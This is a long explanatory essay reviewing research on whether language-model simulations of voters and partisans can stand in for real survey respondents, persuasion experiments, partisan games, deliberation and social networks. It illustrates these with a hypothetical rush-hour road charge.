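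*AI polls are fake polls*, an article on the forecaster Nate Silver's site, argues that polling is fundamentally a way of collecting data, even though forecasters use the results to make predictions. A synthetic sample instead rearranges what the model already knows and what the researcher supplies. *PoSSUM* (2025) likewise argues that synthetic samples must allow "novel learning" before they can be a credible alternative to polls. Its method, which ran during the 2024 presidential campaign, tries to achieve this by having models infer survey answers from people's social media posts.

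New information can make a large difference late in a campaign. In the comparison of final polls, the New York Times/Siena polls missed the margin by an average of 2.1 points, while Emerson, the worst of the five pollsters, missed by 7.15, so new interviews don't ensure accuracy. But a pollster can discover that opinion has changed, which a simulation can do only if somebody supplies the evidence.

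The Senate test was also easy in one respect. Its questions named candidates from known parties, and GPT-6-sol's training data may have included early polls of some races. Those polls would not be leakage, because nobody yet knew the results. A forecast about a proposed charge would have neither advantage.

### A forecast that leaned the other way

In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated voters more realistic by copying how people answer survey questions. They gave their personas invented biographies, memories of important events and, for some, news. Each persona then went through a series of steps to decide whether to vote and for whom. They ran the simulation once, for a single week of the 2026 campaign for the House of Representatives, and used a statistical model to turn the answers into national and district estimates.

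The simulation had Democrats ahead by 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average, and the researchers acknowledge a persistent leftward bias. According to Verasight, Democrats led the national House vote by 13.2 points in the count on 10 November, with some votes still to come. By that count, the simulation was 5.5 points too Democratic and the polls were 4.5 points too Republican. Judging the simulation against the polls would put its error at 10 points, almost twice its error against the count.

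It would be generous to call this a near success, because the simulation leaned towards the Democrats in a year when the polls underestimated them. If the result had matched the polls, the simulation's error would have been 10 points. Jonaitis and colleagues report that adding biographies, memories and news to a simpler version, which used only demographic traits, moved the estimate in the right direction. But Li, Chen and colleagues had found in their 2024 simulations that longer model-written personas move results to the left whoever is winning. One election can't show whether the new personas were more realistic or just had a slant that happened to suit that year.

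The simulated Senate races leaned Republican and the simulated House vote leaned Democratic in the same election, so a standard correction wouldn't work for overall results either.

### Predicting who will disagree and how many will agree

GPT-3's success with COVID-19 depended on predicting which side would be more cautious. Decades of writing about guns, health care and regulation contain that kind of information, and it changes slowly. The number of people who support something depends more on recent events, the details of the proposal and the views of people who rarely write about politics. For example, the 2026 Senate simulation got the direction of most group differences right but put the overall margin almost 6 points too far towards the Republicans.

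Suppose the two parties are the same size, and a simulation correctly predicts that support for the rush-hour charge will be 30 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. If 60% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support the charge, 45% of voters support it overall. If 70% and 40% do, the overall figure is 55%. The predicted gap is correct in both cases, so it isn't enough to tell whether a majority supports the charge.

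Even the direction of the gap is less certain than the COVID-19 result may suggest. Party leaders can take unexpected positions, and many of their supporters may follow. If a Republican governor proposed the charge as a way to cut other taxes, Ohio's Republicans might like it more than its Democrats do. GPT-3 was tested on a pandemic in which both parties' leaders soon took the positions that the earlier arguments pointed to. Kozlowski and colleagues accept that Trump's early statements may have helped set the pattern, but think he was expressing an attitude his supporters already had. We can't tell from one pandemic what such a simulation would have predicted if Trump had campaigned for masks.

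## Predicting which political messages persuade

People's response to a new policy also depends on the arguments they hear for it. A ministry could defend the rush-hour charge as a way to clean the air, speed up buses or cut other local taxes. Testing each argument on real people costs money and takes weeks, but a language model can simulate an audience's reactions to all of them in an afternoon. How persuasive model-written messages are to real people is a separate question.

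### From simulated answers to a treatment effect

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to groups and show each group a different message. A control group sees no message or an unrelated text. Everyone then answers the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in their answers measures the effect of the message.

A simulation copies this design by adding the text each group saw to its personas' prompts. The researcher then subtracts the control group's average answer from each message group's average. If 44% of the simulated public supports the charge without a message and 52% supports it after reading about clean air, the simulated effect is 8 percentage points.

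The errors subtract in the same way:

error in the effect = error with the message − error without it

An error that is the same in both groups therefore disappears. The invented figures below show two simulations of the clean-air message.

| | Support without the message | Support with the message | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 44% | 47% | 3 |
| Simulation A | 56% | 59% | 3 |
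| Simulation B | 44% | 53% | 9 |

Simulation A overstates support by 12 points both among people who read the message and among those who did not, so it gets the message's effect exactly right. Simulation B is much closer to real opinion but predicts three times the real effect. Before a campaign starts, nobody has read the message, so a ministry can usually check only the predicted support among people who have not read it, and on that evidence it would choose simulation B.

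### Seventy survey experiments

*Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2026) provides the most favourable evidence. It uses an archive of 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants. The researchers who ran the experiments had recorded their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that worked. The archive covers social science in general, so only some of the messages were political.

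The team had OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, answer as a representative sample of Americans, and calculated the predicted effects by comparing its answers across groups. These correlated strongly with the real effects. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the team's 2024 working paper (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), had reported a correlation of 0.85 on an earlier version of the archive.

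GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, which average many people's guesses so that some of their mistakes cancel out. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported a similar result for a single large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions, with a correlation of 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for 119 experts. The correlation for GPT-3.5 was only 0.07, so the ability seems to have arrived quite suddenly. According to Bickley, a researcher at the Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the *Nature* study, averaging the model's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone. That suggests the model and the people make partly different mistakes.

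The correlation remained high for the many studies that had not been published or posted when GPT-4's training text ended, so data leakage can't explain the result. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also did well.

Newer work supports the same conclusion. In October 2026, the economist Eva Vivalt published a test of language models on randomized trials that researchers had registered with the American Economic Association and published that year. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) describes the models' accuracy as surprising. Recht, a computer scientist, sees no good reason to treat simulated people as a measurement of real ones, but calls language models excellent at prediction.

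A high correlation across many experiments doesn't guarantee that a simulation can choose between messages on one issue. Suppose two messages about recycling raise support by 10 and 11 points, and two about abortion raise it by 1 and 2. A simulation that predicts 11 and 10 for recycling, and 2 and 1 for abortion, has a correlation of 0.98 across the four messages but picks the wrong message on both issues. The correlation is high because the simulation correctly predicts that opinions on recycling are easier to move than opinions on abortion, which a campaign manager would already know.

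Megastudies, very large experiments that each compare many messages or other interventions on the same outcome, are a better test of this. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested the method on 15 of them, with 606 effects. The correlations were lower than in the main archive but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. A ministry choosing among arguments for the rush-hour charge should expect accuracy closer to the megastudy result.

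GPT-4 also systematically overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to Bickley. It was better at predicting which message would work than how well it would work.

Bickley reports that the predictions were broadly accurate across demographic groups, and somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. This is surprising, because simulations of survey answers have tended to do worst on Republicans. The subtraction may explain it, since a model that makes every simulated Republican too conservative, both with and without a message, can still get the effect of the message right. So the finding is no reason to trust a simulation's estimate of how many Republicans support a policy.

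### When better answers give worse effects

The climate study by Li and Ji is the clearest evidence that a simulation can predict people's answers well but the effects of messages badly. Its 59,508 participants, in 62 countries, each read one of 11 messages or none. Some messages described the scientific consensus or other people's changing habits, and others asked participants to write a letter to a future generation. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, which meant doing extra work to have up to eight trees planted.

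GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered as detailed personas. One was a 39-year-old college-educated American man who put himself at 87 on a scale from 0 (extremely liberal) to 100 (extremely conservative) on social issues, owned a freezer and a vacuum cleaner, and thought that 51% of climate scientists believed in human-caused climate change. Li and Ji compared the models with two simple regressions fitted to real answers. All errors below are in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

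| | Average error on one person's score | Average error on a treatment effect |
|---|---|---|
| Simple regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |
| Language models | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |

The models' error was 1.07 times the regressions' error when predicting individual scores and 2.10 times when predicting effects. The real difference in forecasting skill is probably larger than the 2.10 ratio. Li and Ji compared effects separately for each country and message, which leaves an average of about 80 people in each group. If scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, chance alone would make a perfect forecast look about 3 points wrong. This noise raises the measured error of both the models and the regressions, which brings the ratio closer to 1.

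They then chose the best prompts using only people who had seen no message, as a ministry would have to. The most realistic prompt gave the model six real answers from similar people. It reduced the error on individual scores in all three models, to between 22.8 and 25.0, but usually increased the error on the messages' effects, sometimes by a lot. Claude's error on the effect on tree planting rose from 8.4 points to 44.2, even though the examples came from people in the same country who had read the same message.

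Another prompt made the model work out the persona's environmental values, beliefs and sense of obligation before answering. This reduced the error in predicted effects in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome, to an overall 5.4 to 5.8 points. Its results for realism were mixed, so anyone choosing a prompt by realism alone would not have picked this one, even though it predicted effects more accurately.

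The realism of GPT-4o-mini's answers for a country was also a poor guide to the accuracy of its simulated effects there. Only three countries were among both the ten with the most realistic answers and the ten with the most accurate effects.

The problem was worst for action. Among real people, belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with tree planting, because many people worry about the climate but do little about it. Among GPT-4o-mini's simulated people, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt, 0.49 with the six examples and 0.75 with the reasoning prompt. The model answered the belief and action questions in separate prompts, so it wasn't matching one answer to the other. It seems to overestimate how closely people's actions follow their views.

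Li and Ji also edited three of the messages to remove or reverse their persuasive content. The simulated effects on belief and policy support mostly moved in the expected direction, but the effects on action followed no consistent pattern. Telling the model that behaviour changes less than attitudes improved the predictions for one message, made almost no difference to another, and increased the error on a third by 8 points. A simulation might therefore be of some use in predicting whether an argument makes drivers approve of the rush-hour charge, but much less in predicting whether they leave the car at home.

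Two further climate experiments, one with 5,948 people in 12 countries and the other with 14,837 people in 27 countries, gave the same general result. But Li and Ji tested only small models and only climate messages. Their results don't contradict those of Ashokkumar and colleagues, who used a larger model and survey questions with an American public. Ashokkumar and colleagues also mainly measured correlation, which can be high even when every predicted effect is far too large.

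### Simulated Republicans and rewritten news

An experiment on partisan news shows the inflation in newer models. For *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) chose the ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel, that conservative readers trusted least. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, rewrote the headlines and their short descriptions to make them more acceptable to Republicans.

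In April 2025, 176 Republicans each read a mix of original headlines and versions in which o3-mini had only replaced emotional words with milder ones, such as "attack" with "criticism". In July, another 176 Republicans and 172 Democrats read originals and versions that o3-mini had reframed more thoroughly, for example by presenting a claim as a criticism that others had made. The researchers then created a simulated twin of each reader from the reader's age, gender, race, party identity and general trust in the media, and gave each twin the reader's own rating of how familiar the topic was.

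The table shows how much the rewriting changed Republicans' ratings, in points on seven-point scales. The simulated readers here are o3-mini's.

| Rating by Republicans | Word swaps: real | Word swaps: simulated | Reframing: real | Reframing: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The headline is trustworthy | +0.05 | +0.27 | +0.41 | +0.50 |
| It tells the whole story | −0.01 | +0.25 | +0.19 | +0.48 |
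| I am open to its perspective | +0.04 | +0.29 | +0.32 | +0.53 |
| It is biased against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.38 | −0.96 |

Swapping words in headlines had no detectable effect on how much real Republicans trusted them. Simulated Republicans trusted the reworded headlines more, and the same happened with all five other OpenAI models tested, including GPT-5. An editor who relied on these simulations would have rewritten many headlines without a detectable gain in trust.

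Reframing did work on real Republicans. The simulated gain in trust was only modestly larger than the real one, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The simulated gain was 0.50 and the real gain 0.41 when the researchers analysed people and simulated people together, and 0.54 and 0.37 when they analysed them separately. On completeness and perceived bias, the simulated change was about two and a half times the real one. The simulation correctly predicted that reframing would do more than word swaps, but it overestimated the effects of both.

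The newest models in the test were no better. GPT-5, released in August 2025, gave the largest overestimates of the six models on three of the four ratings in the reframing experiment.

The simulations were also wrong about who would respond to reframing. All six models predicted that it would work better on people who identify strongly with their political side, but among real people this made no difference. Trust in the media did matter, as reframing raised headline trust by 0.36 points among real readers with low media trust and by 0.17 among those with high media trust. Among o3-mini's simulated Republicans, the effect instead grew with media trust, from 0.39 points at low trust to 0.70 at high. A campaign that used the simulation to choose its audience would have targeted the people who were least affected.

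Three of the models (o3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) predicted that liberal readers would react badly to the reframed headlines, but real Democrats trusted those headlines slightly more than the originals. An editor who relied on these predictions might have dropped a useful change because of an objection that no real group of readers had.

Part of the failure may be that the simulated readers judged headlines by their wording, without drawing on familiarity with the topic as real readers did. In the word-swap experiment, real readers' trust in a headline depended more on whether they had seen the topic in the news than on anything else measured. An increase of one standard deviation in familiarity went with 0.87 points more trust among real readers, but only 0.03 points more among simulated readers, whose personas included the same familiarity ratings.

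The real Republicans in this comparison came from an online panel, and in the word-swap experiment about 30% of them were Black and 82% had a degree, so they were hardly typical of the party. This doesn't make the comparison unfair, because the simulated Republicans had the same traits, but the real effects might differ in a representative sample. Another weakness is that o3-mini both wrote the new headlines and simulated the readers. A model may overrate its own style of writing, and the other five models may share this bias because they came from the same company. The experiment can't separate this bias from a mistaken idea of Republicans.

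### A closer match with GPT-5.2

Hoq and Weninger (2026) found a more encouraging result in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*. They had 522 Americans rate the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Of these, 278 saw only the headlines, and 244 also saw a label with an AI system's verdict, such as "Inaccurate" or "Somewhat Accurate". They then had GPT-5.2 (released by OpenAI in late 2025) and two small open models from 2024, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.2 3B, rate the same headlines using personas based on the participants.

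Hoq and Weninger measured the effect of the labels as the share of variation in ratings that the labels explained, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis. The share was 0.3% for real people, 0.2% for GPT-5.2, 0.1% for Gemma and 16.8% for Llama. These figures exaggerate the differences between models because they grow with the square of the effect. Assuming the two groups are equal in size, the effects are roughly 0.11 standard deviations for people, 0.09 for GPT-5.2, 0.06 for Gemma and 0.90 for Llama. Llama's response to the labels was therefore about eight times as large as people's, while GPT-5.2's was close to the human one.

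Comparing effects in standard deviations can also mislead, because simulated answers usually vary less than real ones. A simulated effect that matches the real one in standard deviations may still be smaller in rating points.

GPT-5.2 also matched human partisanship most closely. Real people rated headlines that favoured their own side 0.50 points higher than headlines that favoured the other side. The gap was 0.43 points for GPT-5.2, 0.18 for Gemma and zero for Llama. "Accurate" and "Inaccurate" labels should push ratings in opposite directions, so averaging their effects hides much of the change. When Hoq and Weninger compared the changes in ratings separately for each combination of headline, political group and label, GPT-5.2's changes correlated with the human ones at 0.86, Gemma's at 0.85 and Llama's at 0.72.

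Weak or old models may not fully explain inflated effects, since GPT-5 produced them in the news experiment and is only a few months older than GPT-5.2. The tasks also differed: an explicit verdict on accuracy is a simple cue with a fairly obvious influence on accuracy ratings, whereas a change of tone affects readers more subtly. Hoq and Weninger tested one experiment with one style of prompt, and warn that agreement has to be established separately for each model and hypothesis.

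Simulations can also underestimate effects. In Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, GPT-4o-mini predicted how often a typical user would click on each version of a headline, using an archive of headline experiments run by the website Upworthy. Its predictions recovered only 39% of the real effect.

There is therefore no standard correction for simulated effects. Halving them would suit GPT-4's results in the *Nature* study, but it would make GPT-5.2's estimate of the labels' effect much worse. It would also leave a simulated gain in trust of about 0.14 points from the word swaps, when the real gain was indistinguishable from zero. Within the reframing experiment alone, o3-mini's simulated changes were between 1.2 and 2.5 times the real ones, depending on the rating.

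### Which decisions survive an inflated effect

Suppose a ministry simulates how five arguments affect support for the rush-hour charge. The simulation correctly predicts 45% support without any message and ranks the arguments in the right order, but it predicts that each effect is twice as large as it really is.

| Argument | Real effect (points) | Simulated effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The money will cut other local taxes | 4 | 8 |
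| Buses will be faster | 3 | 6 |
| The air will be cleaner | 2 | 4 |
| There will be fewer accidents | 1 | 2 |
| Other cities have done it | 0.5 | 1 |

If the ministry can afford to test only two arguments on real people, it can use the simulation to choose the right two, taxes and buses. It could also use the simulation to drop the two weakest arguments from a leaflet, or to choose a headline for a leaflet it already plans to send. The exaggeration does no harm in these cases because every option costs the same and the ministry has already decided to act.

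Overestimated effects also don't hinder a propagandist who only needs to rank messages. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write such posts but still be able to pick the most damaging ones from a list.

A decision that depends on the size of the effect may go wrong. The simulation shows the tax argument raising support to 53%, but actual support would reach only 49%. A minister who relied on the simulation and wanted majority support before introducing the charge would go ahead without it.

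The simulation gets the cost of persuasion wrong by the same factor. Suppose a campaign costs $2 million and reaches a million adults. The simulation predicts 80,000 new supporters at $25 each, but the ministry gets 40,000 at $50 each. If a discount for low-income drivers would win supporters at $35 each, the simulation makes the campaign look like the better buy when the discount is. A correct ranking of five messages is therefore little help in judging how any of them compares with changing the policy itself.

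A follow-up study planned around an inflated effect will also be too small. An experiment needs about 610 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 8 points, but about 2,450 for an effect of 4 points, because halving the effect quadruples the required sample. If a ministry recruited 610 people per group and the real effect of its best argument was 4 points, it would have only about a 29% chance of detecting that effect and might well conclude that the argument had failed.

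The example assumes a perfect ranking, but the megastudy results suggest that the order will usually contain mistakes. Swapping the arguments about taxes and buses would lose the ministry one point of support. A more serious mistake would be to trust a ranking of arguments that all have no effect. A simulation will rank those too, and the word swaps show that it may predict a clear gain for each of them. The ministry can't discover this by running the simulation again.

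Li and Ji recommend using simulated effects to generate hypotheses and screen candidate messages, then testing the selected messages on people. They also suggest comparing the simulation with past experiments that used similar messages, and reporting attitudes and behaviour separately. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) show in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* that researchers can combine human data with the model's predictions to get a more precise estimate, which can make the human test cheaper. A ministry that skips this test cannot tell whether its simulation overstates the effects, understates them or predicts effects that don't exist.

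## Simulated partisans talking, cooperating and forming networks

Whether a Republican's dislike of a rush-hour charge spreads or fades depends on whom that person talks to and how much they trust each other. To predict this, a simulation needs simulated partisans who treat one another as real partisans do. Tests of this range from games between two strangers to social networks with hundreds of members.

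### Sharing money with the other side

Researchers measure favouritism with games about money. In the dictator game, one player alone decides how to divide a sum with another. In the trust game, a sender passes money to a receiver, the amount triples, and the receiver decides how much to return. If players know each other's party, favouritism is the difference between what they give to their own side and what they give to the other.

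Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, simulated four such American studies with three base models from 2024 and January 2025. They chose base models to avoid the uniform manner of assistant models. They interviewed a base model many times to produce long life stories, then matched each real player with the story closest in demographic traits.

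They also added two aids to the prompts. One stated the year of the original study through a question and answer about the date. The other, a consistency check, repeated the persona's identity and party during the game and filtered out implausible replies. The table shows average favouritism with Mistral Small 24B, in each game's units of money.

| Study | Real players | Life story only | Story and date | Story and consistency check | All three |
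|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, 2014 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Dictator game, 2019 | 2.40 | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.62 | 2.38 |
| Trust game, 2015 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Trust game, 2019 | 1.94 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.39 | 1.75 |

With both aids, the simulated favouritism came very close to the human figures. Stating the date alone helped little, and in two of the four studies it made the result worse.

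The life stories mattered most for Republicans. In the 2014 dictator game, real Republicans favoured their own side by 0.65. Simulated Republicans with short demographic personas favoured it by only 0.11 to 0.30 across three models and three persona formats, even with both aids, while those with life stories favoured it by 0.58 to 0.73. Life stories helped less consistently in the trust games. In 2019, real Democrats favoured their own side by 2.11, and Mistral Small came closer to this with a short first-person biography (2.20) than with a life story (1.49).

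A simulation can get favouritism right while getting the amounts wrong, because favouritism is the difference between what players give to their own party's supporters and what they give to others. Simulated treatment effects can likewise be right when the simulated answers are wrong. In the 2014 game, Mistral Small's players gave 0.6 to 0.8 more than real players did, whatever the recipient's party.

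The match also may not hold for a new study. All four studies came out before the models did, so their results may have been in the training data. Moon and colleagues tested the two aids only on these four studies, not on a game that nobody had yet played.

Moon and colleagues then used the simulation to investigate why favouritism in the dictator game was more than three times as large in 2019 as in 2014. The 2019 researchers had suggested that this was because Americans had become more partisan. Moon and colleagues changed the year, the wording of the instructions and the participant pool separately. On average, the newer wording, which ended with a reminder in bold of the other player's party, raised simulated favouritism by 1.18. The later year raised it by 0.40, and the pool made almost no difference.

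That is a sensible hypothesis, and researchers could test it on people by running the old and new instructions side by side. Until they do, the simulated result may reflect the model's sensitivity to wording. Michailidis and colleagues cite an audit by Ye and colleagues in which presenting a persona as prose instead of a bulleted list changed cooperation between agents by up to 76 percentage points. Real people's willingness to cooperate is unlikely to depend that much on how their biographies are formatted.

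### Changing minds in conversation

*The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (Chuang, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) was one of two early studies that shaped later work on simulated debate. It used ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, to repeat an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans estimated politically sensitive facts, such as the unemployment rate under Barack Obama. Participants then saw the average guess of others in their own party and could revise theirs. Among real people, the average error fell by 33% of the true value over three rounds. Among simulated partisans with detailed personas, it fell by only 8%, and their partisan bias was about a sixth as large as real people's. When the persona was just "a typical Democrat" or "a typical Republican", the bias ran in the opposite direction to real people's.

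*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to simulate debates on guns, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. The debates included an agent whose only instruction was that it was an American, to show the model's default opinion. The simulated partisans drifted towards that opinion, even when the default agent was absent. Two simulated Republicans became more moderate when they talked to each other, whereas like-minded people often become more extreme. When the researchers retrained another model, Mistral 7B, on partisan text, its agents drifted towards the new bias instead.

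These models are now old, and neither experiment followed individual people. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) used 12 open models from 2024 and 2025 to simulate individual participants in an earlier experiment. Those participants rated how much they believed a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel, on a scale from 0 to 4. They then saw other participants' ratings and reasons, could change their own rating, and chose whom to follow. For each of 341 participants, the researchers wrote a persona from the person's demographic and personality data and showed the model exactly what that person had seen.

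The models' first ratings matched the participants' poorly, with a correlation of 0.31 at best. Two-thirds of the statements were false, and models that reason before answering tended to reject them. Their average rating was 1.45, compared with 2.25 for the participants. The reasoning models may have been better at spotting falsehoods, which would make them worse at simulating someone who believes them.

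Eleven of the 12 models also conformed more than people did. The researchers measured conformity as the correlation between how far others' average rating was from a participant's own and how much that participant then changed their rating. The correlation was about 0.32 for people and reached 0.55 for Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B. OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS 120B was close to the human figure, at 0.38.

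The models mostly chose to follow the same sort of people as the participants did. But for seven of the nine models that completed this stage, the average distance between the model's opinion and the opinions of those it followed was larger than the participants' average of 0.95 points. The models' opinions differed from the participants' to begin with, so a model that followed the same sort of people as a participant would seem unusually open to disagreement.

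In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) used newer models to test how much a simulated person's starting opinion matters. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, before and after each read three Reddit comments. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then simulated each person. When given the person's real starting opinion, five of the six showed no detectable overall bias, although they missed individual answers by 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. When the models had to guess the starting opinion from the persona, all six produced systematically wrong final opinions. Removing the demographic and personality details made no consistent difference in the three models the researchers checked.

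Even when the models started with the right opinions, those opinions changed differently from people's. Most people kept their opinion after reading the comments, and those who did change it often changed it a lot. The models' opinions changed more often but by smaller amounts. The models also failed to predict which comments a person would find most convincing, with correlations close to zero. That test was very demanding because the participants disagreed widely about which comments were best.

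### Deliberation without listening

In both of these experiments, the messages came from real people. When agents write to each other, another problem is that a lively exchange may have little to do with why they change their minds. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested for this with six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6-sol. Each discussion had six simulated Koreans, three on each side of a policy question, who each spoke once per round for three rounds. Between 35% and 50% of GPT-6-sol's agents changed sides, and two other models judged the exchanges respectful and increasingly responsive.

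The researchers then repeated the discussions with each agent seeing only its own earlier statements. In five of the six models, the groups reached nearly the same average split as before. Agents had some influence on each other within individual rooms, mostly on the one question that divided the personas. On most questions, a room ended in much the same place whether it began with everyone on one side, everyone on the other, or an even split. This looks like the drift that Taubenfeld and colleagues found in GPT-3.5, and this model was released more than two years later.

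Far fewer agents changed sides when the prompt included a single line reminding them of their starting position. A modeller can therefore make the simulated public stubborn or persuadable by including or omitting that line, and the transcript won't show which is more realistic.

Jang and colleagues checked part of their method against a real deliberation. In 2017, South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among panel members who took a side, 57.0% favoured resuming at the start, 59.3% after studying the arguments, and 59.2% after a three-day session. The researchers built 498 agents from real respondents' first survey records. The agents' initial support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model, and all six simulations ended with a majority for stopping.

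All six models had memorized the panel's recommendation to resume, but their agents still voted against it. The simulated session was much simpler than the real one, which had experts, moderators and question sessions, and the models ran with their reasoning mode off. These differences can't explain why most models got the panel's opinion wrong before any discussion began.

In another test, agents read an argument against their current view, and the researchers varied only its supposed source. When the prompt attributed the argument to the agent's own previous turn, 81% to 93% of agents changed sides. In every model, fewer agents changed sides when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no source. Real people may also discount what strangers tell them, but they would surely notice if someone claimed they had just argued the opposite of their own view.

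Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated deliberation to collect arguments instead of predicting opinion. A ministry could use the method to find objections to a rush-hour charge that its own staff had missed. Nobody has yet tested whether the arguments include those a real public would raise.

### Who would be friends with whom

Simulations of larger groups also need a network, since people mostly hear from those they know. In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure*, Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues (2026) had five open models from 2024 create friendship networks among 100 personas. The personas came from an ANES survey that had also asked people how many of their friends and family were Democrats or Republicans, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). The researchers could then compare the partisan mix of each persona's simulated network with the mix the real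 person had reported.

The researchers generated 1,000 networks and compared five properties, such as the average number of friends and how often a person's friends know each other, with those of 57 real friendship networks. They counted a network as plausible if all five properties fell within the range of the real networks, and 332 did. The results depended heavily on how many possible friends the model was shown at a time. No network was plausible when it was shown five, but 80% were when it was shown 50.

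Simulated networks with a plausible structure could still have an implausible partisan mix of friends. Qwen2.5 72B and both sizes of Llama 3.1 gave partisans too many friends from their own party and too few from the other. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average error was more than one point on the five-point scale. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B mainly gave everyone, including Republicans, too few Republican friends. Larger models separated the parties more, so they did not produce more realistic networks.

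The researchers also compared networks from the same model that were almost equally segregated overall. A persona's friends could still differ considerably between networks, sometimes by about a full point on the scale. An overall measure of segregation therefore can't show whether the model has correctly placed the people who matter to a policy, such as Republicans with many Democratic friends.

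The survey is an imperfect benchmark because it counts relatives, whom people don't choose, and friends who live nearby, while the models chose among 100 strangers from across the country. That difference may account for some of the excess separation, but it doesn't as easily explain why the models erred in different directions.

### Five hundred partisans on a copy of Twitter

Michailidis and colleagues built a generative agent-based model of a Twitter-like platform to study what happens when simulated partisans choose whom to follow. The model had 500 agents, whose personas came from respondents to the 2020 ANES. At each step, one agent sees ten posts and can repost one, share a news headline with a comment, or do nothing. If it reposts, it sees the author's short public biography and follower count and decides whether to follow the author. Each run had 5,000 steps, an average of ten turns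 per agent, and the researchers ran each version ten times.

The platform came from *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), which found that even this minimal design produced echo chambers, concentrated most of the attention on a small elite, and gave political extremists outsized influence. Larooij and Törnberg then used the platform to test six possible remedies. Because it had so few other features, their results suggested that the structure of social media causes these problems. Michailidis and colleagues, including Törnberg, asked whether the personas might be responsible instead.

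A full persona might describe the agent as a strong Democrat who voted for Joe Biden, loves scientists and hates the National Rifle Association. The love and hate statements came from feeling thermometers, with a respondent's rating of 90 or more for a group turned into love and 10 or less into hate. The researchers first removed the love and hate statements, then also the party label, and finally also the past vote. Even the barest version kept the person's ideology (such as "slightly liberal"), the issues they thought most important, their demographic traits and their hobbies.

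Before each simulation, the agents rated both parties on a feeling thermometer. The researchers used the gap between the two ratings as a measure of affective polarization and compared it with the gap among the real respondents. After each simulation, they compared the share of ties that crossed party lines with the 21.5% found in a study of about 4,000 US state legislators on Twitter. The table shows the results with GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model.

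| What the persona leaves out | Thermometer gap between the parties | Ties across party lines |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 points wider than in the survey | Almost none |
| Love and hate statements | Matches the survey | Almost none |
| Those and the party label | Narrower than in the survey | Republicans close to the Twitter figure, Democrats below it |
| Those, the party label and the past vote | Narrower still | Democrats also close to the Twitter figure |

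No version matched every benchmark. The second version's persona gave the right thermometer gap but produced a network in which the parties hardly mixed. In the third and fourth versions, Democrats followed enough Republicans, but the agents disliked the other party less than real people do. A modeller who checked only one of these benchmarks would have chosen a version that failed the other. To avoid this, modellers in other fields prefer to match several patterns at once.

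The 15-point excess is surprising because the full personas already included love and hate statements that came from the same kind of rating the agents then had to give. With the party label, simulated Democrats all described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and simulated Republicans said the same of Democrats. Removing the party label changed these judgements, but removing the love and hate statements did not.

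Removing the partisan statements only from the agents' public biographies barely changed the network. The agents seem to have separated mainly because of the personas in their own prompts, and much less because of what they learned about each other. The echo chambers on this platform are therefore at least partly a product of the personas, which makes them weaker evidence about social media.

The researchers also tried to make politics less dominant by telling half the agents that they loved soccer and half that they hated it. Political polarization didn't change in any version. But as the researchers removed the political statements, agents began to separate a little by their views on soccer.

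Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the cause is salience, meaning how much something is on a person's mind. A survey records a position on every question, including those the person never thinks about, and in a persona each answer becomes an instruction that always applies. For example, a woman who mentions her party once every four years becomes an agent who considers it before every click. If that is right, writing "opposes the rush-hour charge" into a persona could turn a passing opinion into part of the agent's identity. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not measure how much the real respondents cared about each answer.

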